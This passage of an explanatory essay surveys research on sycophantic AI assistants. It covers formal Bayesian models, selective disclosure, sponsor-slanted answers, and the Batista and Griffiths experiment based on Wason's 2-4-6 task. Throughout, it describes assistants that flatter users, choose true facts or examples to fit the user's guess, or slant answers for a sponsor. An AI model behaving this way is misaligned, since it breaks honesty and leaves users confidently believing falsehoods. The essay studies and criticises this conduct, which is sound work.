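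Strong evidence helps her more than weak evidence does. If each fact supports a true claim 90% of the time, and she knows this, false certainty can be stable only when the assistant has at least seven facts to choose from. With seven, 95% of its answers would have to be flattery. That threshold falls as the number of facts grows, but never below 44%.

The model also assumes an endless supply of new facts, which is realistic for daily news but less so for a settled historical question. Suppose there are only 100 facts, of which 60 support the true claim, and the assistant never repeats itself. It could give her the 40 opposing facts first, which would raise her odds on the falsehood to about 11 million to 1. It would then have only supporting facts left, and once she had seen them all, her odds would be 3,325 to 1 in favour of the truth. The order would do lasting harm only if she stopped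 asking too soon or made an important decision before then.

### A sponsor instead of a flatterer

Selection can also serve someone other than the user. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of firms that advertise only some features of a product and mutual fund companies that promote the funds that have done best. An assistant with a sponsor might do the same, and its slant would be the same for every user, since the sponsor wants them all to believe the same thing.

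Suppose that, regardless of who is asking, the assistant reports a fact against the true claim with probability *s* if it has one, and otherwise picks a fact at random. The share of reports that support the claim is then 0.6(1 − *s*) + 0.6ᵏ*s*. A flattering assistant gives a convinced doubter the same share of supporting reports, so the thresholds are also the same, at 5/12 with two facts and about 17% with ten.

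A flattering assistant slants its answers against the truth only when the user doubts it, so some users end up believing the truth and others the falsehood. A sponsor's assistant gives everyone the same slanted mixture from the first answer. Above the threshold, all naive users eventually become certain of the same falsehood, and below it, they all learn the truth. With ten facts and interference in half the answers, flattery permanently misleads 30% of users who start from even odds, while a fixed slant misleads all of them.

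A fixed slant can also mislead a user quickly. In the same case, a user who starts from even odds needs only about 30 reports on average to become 99% sure of the falsehood. With only two facts to choose from, the slant is barely above its threshold, and she needs about 300.

Users of a flattering assistant who compare notes may find that they disagree, which is at least a hint that something is wrong, but users of a slanted assistant will find that they agree and may well take that as confirmation.

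### Reading silence as bad news

In economic theory, a person who can hide evidence but can't fake it may have little power to mislead. The classic argument comes from papers that Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman published separately in 1981. In a simple example, each seller has a product of quality 1 to 5 and can either prove its quality or say nothing. If buyers took silence to mean average quality, which is 3, sellers of 4s and 5s would speak up. Silence would then mean an average of 2, so sellers of 3s would speak up too, followed by sellers of 2s. Only sellers of 1s would stay silent, and buyers would know it. Economists call this process unravelling.

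The argument holds only if the buyer knows what the seller could have shown her. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study an expert who can run extra experiments in private and hide the results. If the other party knows the maximum number of experiments, the expert can prove there is nothing to hide by running that many uninformative ones and disclosing them all. If she is unsure of the maximum, the expert can no longer prove this, and her suspicion can make the expert less credible. Their main example is drug companies, which sometimes conceal or delay unfavourable trial results. Of 4,209 trials due to report to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019, about 41% did so within the required year.

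Chatbot users know even less about what they are missing, since they usually don't know how many relevant facts the assistant had. Even a user who knew the number would see only a few of those facts in a short answer. Farina and colleagues analyse this problem with a model based on Milgrom's, in which a sender holds *N* pieces of evidence and can show at most *K*. In equilibrium, the sender shows the *K* most favourable pieces and the receiver takes this into account. She isn't fooled, but she learns almost nothing when *N* is large and *K* is small.

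In the running example, suppose an assistant always looks for a fact against the claim and has ten facts to choose from. It will find one 99.4% of the time if the claim is true and 99.99% of the time if it is false. When a user who knows this hears an opposing fact, she lowers her odds on the claim by 0.6%, while a naive user, who takes the fact for a fair sample, lowers hers by a third.

The naive user draws no conclusions from what is missing, but this doesn't make her a bad Bayesian. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, consider a receiver who estimates an unknown number by averaging whatever observations she sees, together with a starting value:

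$$a=\frac{\eta a_0+\sum_{i\in S} v_iX_i}{\eta+\sum_{i\in S} v_i}$$

Here *a*₀ is the starting value and η is its weight, *S* is the set of observations she sees, and *vᵢ* is the weight of observation *Xᵢ*. Cao and Sun prove that this average is exactly the estimate Bayes' rule gives to someone who believes that each observation is an independent measurement of the number with normally distributed error, and that whoever chose what to show her did so without regard to the number or to the observations' values. When someone has selected the evidence, the second belief is false, and because she assigns selection zero probability, her model is misspecified. As she sees more observations, her starting value matters less and her estimate approaches the average of what others choose to show her.

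Showing such a receiver both sides doesn't necessarily help. In another of Cao and Sun's examples, one fifth of the observations are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. If she sees equal numbers of each, she estimates 6.5. Similarly, an assistant that always reported one fact for a claim and one against it would not change the belief of the naive user in the running example, even though 60% of the facts favour the truth.

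Opposed advocates can give a naive receiver a more accurate estimate under the right rules. Suppose one advocate wants a high estimate and the other a low one. Each has a large pool of observations, with a slot reserved for every item, and must leave the slot empty if they withhold the item. The first then fills about a fifth of the slots with 9s, the second fills about four fifths with 4s, and the receiver arrives at 5. If the advocates can instead fill the empty slots with their favourite observations, she is back at 6.5. Leaving the slots empty corrects her estimate because rare evidence then takes up less room than common evidence, but a chatbot's answer has no such slots.

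### Whether people notice what is missing

Cao and Sun's receiver ignores selection completely, but they point out that experiments support insufficient scepticism instead. In the experiment in Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), senders decided whether to reveal private information to a receiver. They disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

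Farina and colleagues tested the effects of selecting evidence as well as hiding it. Senders could show one or three pieces of evidence, and the pool they drew from held either no more pieces than they could show, or 10, or 50. Both sides knew the size of the pool, so receivers' mistakes could not come from misjudging it. Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, but their guesses were too optimistic under all six combinations of these conditions. Their mistakes were about the same size whether the sender had hidden evidence or selected it. Selection caused more error overall because it was far more common.

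A minority of senders were more honest than the theory predicts. They consistently held back their most favourable evidence when it would have misled the receiver, which made messages more informative on average. The experiment is also relevant to rules that would require an assistant to back up every answer with evidence. Farina and colleagues conclude that forcing senders to show a fixed number of items achieves little when the pool is large, because those senders already fill nearly all the space with their best evidence.

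*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports the closest experiment to a truthful flatterer. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting. A control group saw the same numbers, plus a 70 for each hidden number below 100 and a 130 for each hidden number above it, which removed the selection problem.

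In one task, the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90, which average 110. Participants who guessed high saw only the first four, which average 130. To correct for the selection, they only had to realise that two low numbers were missing and count each as 70, which gives 110. The control group's average estimate was 109.8. Those who saw the selected numbers gave an average estimate of 119.4, about halfway between the true average and the 130 they would have reached by ignoring the missing numbers.

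Overall, selection raised the average by between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 0 is the correct Bayesian answer and 1 is complete neglect of the missing numbers. But 87% of the participants who answered consistently either corrected for the selection exactly or ignored it completely. Across the three versions of the experiment that Enke pooled, 51 of 224 participants ignored the missing numbers completely or almost completely. The naive user therefore represents a sizeable minority of people fairly accurately and everyone else poorly.

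Enke concludes that, for many people, the missing numbers didn't come to mind at all. Arithmetic was mostly not the difficulty, since almost 80% of participants could say what the average would be if all the numbers were above 100, or all below it. In another version, the computer left out numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for, and many participants still just averaged what they saw. Participants were also more likely to neglect the missing numbers when the visible ones were harder to average, which suggests that people who are busy making sense of an answer are less likely to wonder what it leaves out.

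Feedback on six earlier tasks made no noticeable difference, although repeated feedback did help in the game of Jin and colleagues. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the average neglect from 0.5 to 0.3, and the median from 0.5 to 0.1. But these participants knew that there were six numbers and how the computer chose among them, so once they thought of the missing ones they could estimate them. A chatbot user given the same hint would have a reason to doubt that the facts she was shown were a fair sample, but no way to calculate how far off they were.

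## A user who asks for evidence and gets examples that fit her guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, give the example of a user who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer or it's just her. The chatbot will probably agree with her, and would probably also agree with someone who asked whether films were getting shorter. Suppose it backs up its answer with a list of long recent films. The films may all be real, but the chatbot chose them to match her theory, while she takes them as typical of what cinemas have been showing.

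Batista and Griffiths model this user as a Bayesian who assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses about the world. She picks one as her guess, with a probability equal to her belief in it, and tells the assistant. The sycophantic assistant draws its next example from her guess, so she sees what she would typically see if the guess were true. She then updates as though the example had come from the world, as it would have if the assistant were impartial and ignored her guess.

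### Why the average belief does not move

Let *p*(*h*) be her current belief in hypothesis *h*, and *p*(*d* | *h*) the probability of example *d* if *h* is true. Averaged over the guesses she might make and the examples she might then see, her new belief in *h* is

$$\sum_{d}\frac{p(d\mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'}p(d\mid h')\,p(h')}\times\sum_{h^*}p(d\mid h^*)\,p(h^*)=\sum_{d}p(d\mid h)\,p(h)=p(h)$$

The fraction is Bayes' rule. The sum after it is the chance that she sees *d*, given that the assistant draws *d* from whichever guess *h*\* she picked. That sum equals the fraction's denominator, so the two cancel. Adding up what remains over all possible examples gives her old belief, because their probabilities under *h* sum to one.

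In the running example, suppose that the claim is true but she gives it only a 20% chance. The assistant produces a report supporting the claim 60% of the time if she voices the claim and 40% of the time if she voices its opposite, so 44% of first reports support the claim. A supporting report raises her belief to 27.3% and an opposing one lowers it to 14.3%, so her average belief stays at exactly 20%. An impartial assistant would give a supporting report 60% of the time, and her average belief would rise to 22.1% after one report and eventually to 100%.

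The equation does not depend on which hypothesis is true, so a group of such users learns nothing on average. Individual users can still change their minds a great deal. Batista and Griffiths point out that someone who sticks to one guess keeps getting samples from it and becomes more confident in it.

### Where each user ends up

The user picks a new guess each round in the paper's argument about the average, but keeps her first guess in its argument about the individual. The paper doesn't derive what a user who keeps picking new guesses ends up believing, but the answer follows from its assumptions.

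If she picks each guess with probability equal to her current belief in it, the chance of seeing any particular example is the average of its probabilities under her hypotheses, weighted by how much she believes each one. She would forecast the next example the same way, so each example has exactly the probability she gave it.

A theorem Joseph Doob proved in 1949 covers this situation. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) explains that someone who generates data from her own forecasts and updates after each observation will eventually settle on a single hypothesis, provided that different hypotheses predict different data. The chance that she settles on any given hypothesis equals the probability she gave it at the start. So a user with a prior of 0.2 on the truth ends up certain of a falsehood 80% of the time.

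Fong and colleagues use the theorem to measure uncertainty. In one demonstration, they start with ten real observations, which give an estimate of 1.84 for a quantity whose true value is 2. They then repeatedly simulate 1,000 more observations from their own forecasts. Each run produces a different final estimate, and the spread of these estimates shows the uncertainty left by the ten real observations. The assistant's user goes through one such run, but she thinks the simulated observations are real, so she mistakes its final estimate for a discovery.

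Her examples look just as they would if the assistant had secretly picked a hypothesis at random at the start, with probabilities matching her beliefs, and then reported faithfully from a world where it was true. She therefore becomes confident as fast as someone who is really learning. In the running example, a user who starts from even odds needs about 60 reports on average to become 99% sure of one view or the other, the same number she would need with an impartial assistant.

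Only what she learned before the conversation protects her. If she begins 88% sure of the truth, her chance of becoming certain of something false is 12%, the same as her initial doubt. With Chandra and colleagues' flattering assistant at π = 0.5, half of the answers were impartial, which cut that chance to 0.4%.

A user who keeps her first guess throughout is as likely to become certain of something false as a user who picks a new guess each round, provided she picks that first guess according to her beliefs. With a prior of 0.2 on the truth, she picks a false guess 80% of the time and then becomes certain of it. Her first guess therefore settles the outcome. When users start from even odds and pick a new guess each round, only 52% end up certain of the view they voiced first, so the first guess hardly matters.

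The 80% figure depends on her choosing guesses in proportion to her beliefs. Suppose she instead always voices the view she currently thinks is more likely. If she starts by giving the truth a 20% probability in the running example, she ends up certain of the falsehood 88% of the time. The same habit helps her if she starts at 80%, since she then ends up certain of the truth 88% of the time.

Cognitive scientists had already studied a related process in which each person in a chain learns from examples that the previous person produced. According to *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), the hypotheses in such a chain come to follow the learners' prior distribution, much as they do here. But each learner starts afresh with only the previous person's examples, so confidence doesn't build up along the chain, whereas the chatbot user keeps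 all her examples and becomes certain.

### Whether her own checks would help

The naive user who becomes certain of a falsehood after hearing 45% supporting reports could in principle notice that something was wrong. After 1,000 reports, she would have about 450 supporting ones, but she should expect only about 400 if the claim is false. Luck would produce a count that high less than one time in a thousand.

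A user whose examples come from her own guesses finds no such gap. If she becomes certain that the claim is false, close to 40% of the reports will have supported it. Any check she runs on the examples alone will pass exactly as often as it would if her model of the assistant were correct. A check designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time will raise the alarm 5% of the time. She can't correct her error from the examples, so it can last indefinitely.

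She could learn more by comparing the examples with her guesses. An impartial assistant's reports would not depend on what she had just said, but these reports support the claim 60% of the time after she voices it and 40% of the time after she voices the opposite. She can only see this difference if she keeps changing her mind. If she starts from even odds, she voices the view she eventually rejects only about 17 times on average, however long the conversation lasts, which is usually too few to tell 60% from 40%. A user who never changes her guess has nothing to compare. Either user could voice a view she doesn't hold and see whether the examples change to fit it, but someone who assigns zero probability to this kind of assistant has no reason to try.

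### The positive test strategy

Psychologists have long known that people tend to look for cases that fit their theories. The standard demonstration is a task Peter Wason introduced in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sequences, telling them whether each one fitted. Many guessed something like "numbers going up by two" and proposed sequences such as 8-10-12. These always fitted, because the rule was any three increasing numbers. Only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right the first time they announced one (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., *Failing to Falsify*, 2026).

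This looks like a plain mistake, but Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that it is often a good way to find out that a theory is wrong. They called it the *positive test strategy*, which means testing cases where the theory says that something will happen. Suppose that a theory about who gets a disease picks out about as many people as really get it, and that this is a fraction *t* of the population. Then

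$$\frac{P(\text{a positive test refutes the theory})}{P(\text{a negative test refutes the theory})}\approx\frac{1-t}{t}$$

If a disease affects 10% of people, a researcher testing a theory of who has it is nine times as likely to find an error by examining someone predicted to be ill as by examining someone predicted to be healthy. Wason's task was unusual because the guesses that came to mind were narrower than the rule, so testing an example that fit a guess could never refute it.

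A positive test, in which someone checks a case she expects to fit her theory, is useful because the case may not fit. For example, a researcher may examine a person she expects to be ill and find that he is healthy. When the assistant draws its examples from the user's theory, every example fits and the test is useless.

People ask search engines and chatbots questions in much the same way. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and to write a search query about it. People tended to write queries about benefits if they thought it was healthy and about risks if they thought it was unhealthy. Only 8% said they had worded the query to confirm what they believed.

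The queries then influenced what people concluded. In another study, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to see ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed by about half a standard deviation on nuclear energy, gas prices and crime rates, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. An assistant can therefore support a user's theory just by answering the question she asked, even if it has no tendency to flatter.

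### The experiment

To test their prediction, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online for a version of Wason's task in which the rule was "all three numbers must be even". An assistant running on GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences, and participants did not propose any of their own. They saw three sequences, starting with 2-4-6. After each one, they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100.

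Batista and Griffiths gave the assistant different instructions for each of five groups.

| What the assistant did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Showed even numbers that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Showed even numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
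| Ran the task with no further instructions (default) | 5.9% |

Confidence changed as the theory predicts. Between the first and last ratings, it rose by an average of 9.5 points among participants who saw sequences that fitted their guesses, and by 5.4 points among those who used the default assistant. It fell by 20.6 points among those who saw sequences that contradicted their guesses, and by 56.8 points among those who saw random sequences. Most of the gap between the groups comes from these falls. Over 70% of the people who saw random sequences still had the wrong rule at the end, so they had good reason to be less sure. The confirming and default assistants mainly kept people from losing confidence when they should have.

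An ideal Bayesian would have reacted far more strongly to a confirming sequence than the participants did. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 100 and she is choosing between "even numbers going up by two", which allows 48 sequences, and "any three even numbers", which allows 125,000. If she thinks 8-10-12 was drawn at random from the sequences that fit the rule, seeing it multiplies her odds on the narrower rule by about 2,600. If she knows that the assistant shows only sequences that fit her guess, her odds shouldn't change, because it would have shown her something like 8-10-12 under either rule. Participants who saw two such sequences became more confident by less than ten points. Some may have started out too confident to gain much more, but the result supports only the direction of the prediction, not its size.

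The evidence that sycophancy hinders discovery is weaker than it appears from the table. The most direct test of the theory compares sequences that fitted the guess with sequences that broke it, and the difference was not statistically significant (8.4% against 14.1%, *p* = 0.143). The default assistant did significantly worse than the assistant that gave sequences breaking the guess, but only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.043). The clearest difference, 5.9% for the default assistant against 29.5% for random sequences, came from an exploratory comparison, though it is too large to be due to chance.

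Contradicting the user's guess may have helped so little because the assistant's examples still fit other wrong guesses. Batista and Griffiths give 2-8-14 as a sequence the assistant might show someone who guessed "increases by two". It rules out her guess but still fits "even numbers going up in equal steps". A random sequence such as 40-6-22 would rule out every guess about order. If this explanation is right, a fair sample would help a user much more than examples chosen to contradict her guess.

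In the random group, 16.1% of participants left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming sequences. This difference probably doesn't explain the main results. If everyone who left the random group had failed to find the rule, around 25% of the group would still have found it. If the confidence of those who left had not changed, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

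The task was also short and unimportant to participants. The median participant took 5.4 minutes, everyone earned $1.10, and each person saw two sequences after 2-4-6. Three rounds can't test the theory's most worrying prediction, which is that certainty builds up over hundreds of rounds.

The participants' preference for positive tests can't explain the differences between groups, because Batista and Griffiths assigned people at random and the assistant chose the sequences. That preference may have made the task harder for everyone, if people who had thought of one rule were slow to consider others. Klayman and Ha noted that when the rule is "three even numbers", someone who believes it is "increasing by two" can discover her mistake by testing 1-3-5, which fits her guess but not the rule. People testing their own guesses would have had that chance, but the confirming assistant removed it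 by showing only sequences that fitted both the guess and the rule.

It is less clear why the default assistant did as badly as the one told to confirm guesses. Batista and Griffiths suggest several reasons, including training that rewards agreement and a tendency to treat a request for help as a request for verification. The model might also prefer positive tests itself. When Jhaveri and colleagues had eleven language models solve puzzles like Wason's, GPT-4o proposed about four sequences that fitted its current guess for every one that didn't. Newer models may have less of this habit. In a similar game about categories, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) report in *FALSIFYBENCH* that positive tests made up only 27.3% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for models without extended reasoning. But a model that tests its own guesses well might still confirm a user's, and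 these studies didn't examine that.

No direct replication seems to have appeared yet. The experiment had no group that worked without an AI, so it can't show whether the default assistant left people worse off than they would have been alone. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included such a group in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* and found the opposite pattern in people's choices.

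## A user who has to work out how far to trust the assistant

None of the users described so far considers that the assistant might be flattering her or choosing examples to fit her guess. A user who suspects flattery, as Torres and Brooks eventually did, has to use the same answers to judge both whether the claim is true and how strong the answers are as evidence.

Chandra and colleagues model such a user, whom they call the *informed user*. She knows exactly how a flattering assistant picks its answers and is unsure only how often the assistant flatters. She starts by treating every sycophancy rate π from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each answer, she revises her beliefs about the claim and π jointly.

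The informed user's reasoning is defined in four levels. The impartial assistant, at level 0, doesn't take the user into account. The naive user, at level 1, interprets every answer as coming from a level-0 assistant. The sycophantic assistant, at level 2, picks the answer that would most please a level-1 user. The informed user, at level 3, interprets answers as coming from a level-2 assistant whose π she doesn't know. The assistant answers her as if she were at level 1, so it is always one of the assistants she considers possible. Her model is therefore not misspecified, unlike the naive user's.

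### What agreement tells her

If the assistant is free to invent facts, a flattering answer always agrees with what the user has just said, so an answer that disagrees must be impartial. She gives that answer full weight, and it changes her odds by a factor of 1.5. She discounts an answer that agrees, because it might be flattery.

If she has just voiced a doubt, the chance of a report against the claim is 0.6 + 0.4π if the claim is false and 0.4 + 0.6π if it is true. Her average estimate of π is one half at the start, which makes these chances 0.8 and 0.7, so such a report raises her odds that the claim is false by a factor of only 1.14. If she were sure that π was 0.9, the factor would be 1.02.

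She can estimate π by comparing the answers she gets when she voices the claim with those she gets when she voices its opposite. With this assistant, the share of reports that support the claim differs between the two cases by exactly π.

As with the user whose examples came from her own guesses, the comparison works only if she voices both views. If the claim is true, π is 0.5, and she always voices doubt, 70% of the reports will oppose the claim. She would expect the same percentage if the claim were false and π were 0.25, so no number of further answers can separate the two explanations. Starting from even odds, she would move slightly towards the view she kept voicing and remain 60% sure that the claim is false.

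An assistant that only flatters (π = 1) can't teach her anything about the claim. Her confidence in the claim would always stay between 40% and 60%, whereas a naive user becomes certain of one view or the other.

### What happened in the simulations

Chandra and colleagues simulated the informed user with the same settings as before. At every sycophancy rate, far fewer informed users than naive ones became 99% sure of the falsehood. On average, informed users learned roughly how sycophantic their assistant was. They grew confident in the truth when π was low, but when it was high they discounted the answers and stayed close to even odds.

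Flattery still misled some informed users. With an assistant that could invent facts, the rate of false confidence was significantly above the impartial baseline at every simulated π from 0.1 to 0.5. The rate declined from 0.6 on, because a user can quickly detect an assistant that flatters her most of the time. Random inventions generally misled fewer informed users than flattery did, except when π was 0.8 or more. Inventions are hard to detect at those rates because they don't follow the user's opinions and she gets few real facts to compare them with.

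Restricting the assistant to true facts had protected naive users, but informed users became falsely confident more often with this assistant than with one that invented facts. Their rate of false confidence rose with π and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selecting among true facts leaves weaker statistical evidence than inventing facts.

If the claim is true and π is 0.5, 80% of the reports from an assistant that invents facts support the claim after the user voices it, and 30% do after she voices the opposite. For an assistant that picks from two true facts, the figures are 72% and 48%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 24, so the user needs about four times as many answers to detect it equally reliably.

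There may be a second, less alarming reason. True facts carry more information about the claim than inventions do, so an informed user becomes confident sooner, sometimes of the wrong thing. If she knew that the assistant always tried to flatter her but had to choose between two true facts, she would learn faster from it than from an impartial assistant. Whenever it disagreed with her, she could conclude that both facts went against her, which would change her odds by a factor of 2.25. By Kullback–Leibler divergence, each answer would give her 20% to 45% more information than an impartial one, depending on which view she had voiced.

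### A ceiling on her false confidence

The simulations leave open how bad the informed user's position could get. Because her model is correct, probability theory sets a limit.

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* uses the example of a gambler's money. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets against a hypothesis at the odds the hypothesis implies. If the hypothesis is true, each bet is fair, and a gambler who can never lose more than the first dollar is unlikely to get rich.

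When the claim is true, the informed user's odds on the falsehood stay the same on average, like the gambler's money. Suppose she starts from even odds and voices a doubt. If the claim is true, she expects an opposing report with probability 0.7, which would multiply her odds on the falsehood by 8/7, and a supporting report with probability 0.3, which would multiply them by 2/3. The average multiplier is 0.7 × 8/7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 1.

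The same thing happens in every round. Let *O* be her current odds on the falsehood, and let *P*(*d* | true) and *P*(*d* | false) be her forecasts of answer *d* under each hypothesis, averaged over her current beliefs about π. If the claim is true, her expected odds after the next answer are

$$\sum_{d}P(d\mid\text{true})\times O\,\frac{P(d\mid\text{false})}{P(d\mid\text{true})}=O\sum_{d}P(d\mid\text{false})=O$$

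Ville's inequality now applies to this user, as it did to the user of an impartial assistant. If the claim is true and she starts from even odds, her chance of *ever* becoming 99% sure that it is false is at most 1 in 99.

This holds on average over assistants if π is drawn at random from her prior, which makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. For a particular π, her forecasts may be inaccurate until she has learned the rate, and her risk can be higher or lower than 1 in 99.

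Chandra and colleagues plot the risk separately for each rate π, so the ceiling limits the average risk across all possible rates, not the risk at each one. The risk could exceed 5% for at most about a fifth of those rates. For naive users of an assistant that invents facts, the average risk over the same range is more than 25%.

A "significant" excess over the baseline can therefore be very small. With 10,000 conversations at each setting, a rise from 0.5% to 0.8% would pass the usual significance test. Part of the excess could arise even if she knew π exactly. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) explains that Ville's bound is exact only when the odds never jump past the threshold. In the running example, an impartial assistant's answers make her odds jump from 86 to 130, and this overshoot keeps the risk at 0.8% instead of 1.01%.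 Discounted answers move her odds in smaller steps, so her risk can come closer to the bound.

Chandra and colleagues describe some of the remaining increases as small but argue that they matter at scale. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

The informed user's errors also don't last. A quantity like the gambler's money has zero probability of growing without limit, so her odds on the falsehood can't grow without limit either, except perhaps at a set of values of π that her prior gives no weight. She can't stay undecided forever, because an undecided user keeps voicing both views, and she eventually learns both π and the truth by comparing them. So for almost every π, she ends up certain of the truth. The known exception is an inventing assistant with π = 1.

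The user may need a long time to learn the truth. At π = 0.9, with inventions allowed, even a user who knew the rate would need more than 1,000 answers on average to become 99% sure of the truth, compared with 60 from an impartial assistant. In the simulations, informed users of very sycophantic assistants stayed near even odds because 100 rounds were too few.

A guarantee that holds for "almost every" value can still exclude many values. Doob's theorem, which generally guarantees that a Bayesian with a correct model learns the truth, has the same qualification. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) repeats a standard criticism that if a prior puts all its weight on one value, the theorem still applies but guarantees success only when that value is the true one. The naive user puts all her weight on π = 0, so the theorem guarantees that she learns the truth only if π is 0. An informed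 user with a uniform prior gives some weight to every range of rates, so the guarantee covers nearly all the assistants she might meet.

The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title therefore covers two very different results. A user who rules out flattery can become permanently certain of something false, while a user who allows for flattery and knows what it looks like has a small risk of being temporarily confident in something false.

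### The comparison with Bayesian persuasion

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's position to a well-known result in economics. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate but must report the full result.

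A fully accurate investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. It points to guilt in 60% of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

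This supports the claim that knowing a source's strategy doesn't make someone immune to it. But the judge never believes anything false about the odds. When she convicts, she correctly thinks there is a 50% chance that the defendant is innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can produce any spread of beliefs in a rational receiver, provided that those beliefs average to her prior. The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts once her belief in guilt reaches a threshold, and he raises it exactly that far in as many cases as possible.

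He gains much less when the threshold is high. If the judge required 99% certainty, the best possible investigation would raise convictions only from 30% to 30.3%. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, he could get at most 1 in 99 innocent defendants convicted, the same limit as for the informed user. This kind of persuasion is therefore more dangerous where people act on moderate confidence, such as when choosing a restaurant, than where they act only when nearly certain.

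The analogy is loose because the judge knows exactly which investigation the prosecutor chose, whereas the informed user has to infer π. The prosecutor also wants a particular verdict, while the flatterer agrees with whatever the user has just said.

### A user who trusts sources that agree with her

The informed user becomes suspicious when an assistant agrees with her too often. Many people instead take agreement as a sign that a source is well informed. This is sensible when their own judgment is unbiased and the source doesn't know what they think. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows that relying on agreement can badly mislead people whose judgment is even slightly biased.

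The user in the model considers a long series of issues, such as how well masks work or how much fraud there was in an election, and never learns the right answers. On each issue she has her own reasoning, which is a weak guide to the truth, and a report from a source whose quality she doesn't know. The source's accuracy, α, is the correlation across issues between its reports and the truth, and its bias, β, is the correlation between its reports and the position conservatives favour. In the main case, that position is unrelated to the truth. Her own reasoning has an accuracy *a* and a bias *b*, defined in the same way.

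She knows *a*, but she is certain that *b* is zero. Gentzkow and colleagues cite evidence that people have such biases without noticing them. The yardstick could also be something else she trusts without question, such as her mother, the Bible, or scientists. Without any yardstick, she could never learn which sources to trust.

Over many issues, she learns the correlation between the source's reports and her own reasoning, which is *a*α + *b*β. Because she thinks her reasoning is unbiased, she assumes that the whole correlation comes from accuracy and divides it by *a*. Her long-run trust in the source is

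$$\text{trust}=\frac{a\alpha+b\beta}{a}=\alpha+\frac{b\beta}{a}$$

If her reasoning really is unbiased, the second term disappears and she learns each source's true accuracy, however weak her reasoning is. If *b* is not zero, she overrates sources that share her bias and underrates those with the opposite bias. Dividing by *a* magnifies this error, so it is largest for people whose reasoning is weakest.

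Take a user with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, and three sources.

| Source | Accuracy | Bias | Correlation with her reasoning | Her trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Like-minded | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Opposed | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

She trusts the like-minded source most and thinks the opposed source is worthless, although the two are equally accurate and each is half as accurate as the neutral one. If she relies on the like-minded source and gives its reports the weight she thinks they deserve, her average squared error is 1.03. It would be 0.64 with the neutral source, and 1.00 if she ignored all three sources and assumed every issue was average.

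In this example, her model fits all the correlations she observes, so she cannot tell from the data that it is wrong, and more issues only make her surer of the wrong ranking. However, with reasoning this weak, she needs about 2,500 issues to estimate her trust in a source to within a standard error of 0.1, and tens of thousands to tell 0.12 from 0.13. For most people, first impressions of a source would therefore matter more than the long-run result.

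A user who is also unsure how good her own reasoning is may become overconfident in it. In an extension of the model, a biased user sometimes sees stronger correlations than her reasoning's true accuracy allows. She can't explain them by bias, so she concludes she is a better judge than she thought. Gentzkow and colleagues prove that users in this extension are never underconfident.

Consulting more sources may not help either. A biased user with access to several may combine them into a result that shares her bias. In some cases, people with opposite biases disagree more when they see every source than when each follows only one. Competition can also make the problem worse. In the model, a single profit-seeking news outlet chooses to be accurate and neutral because it serves users with either bias. When entry costs are low, however, some outlets become partisan and win the full trust of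 users who share their bias.

### When the source knows what she thinks

Gentzkow and colleagues assume that the source's reports don't depend directly on the user's own reasoning. This is reasonable for a newspaper but not for an assistant that has just read the user's opinion. If the assistant leans towards that opinion, she will overrate the assistant even if her own reasoning is unbiased.

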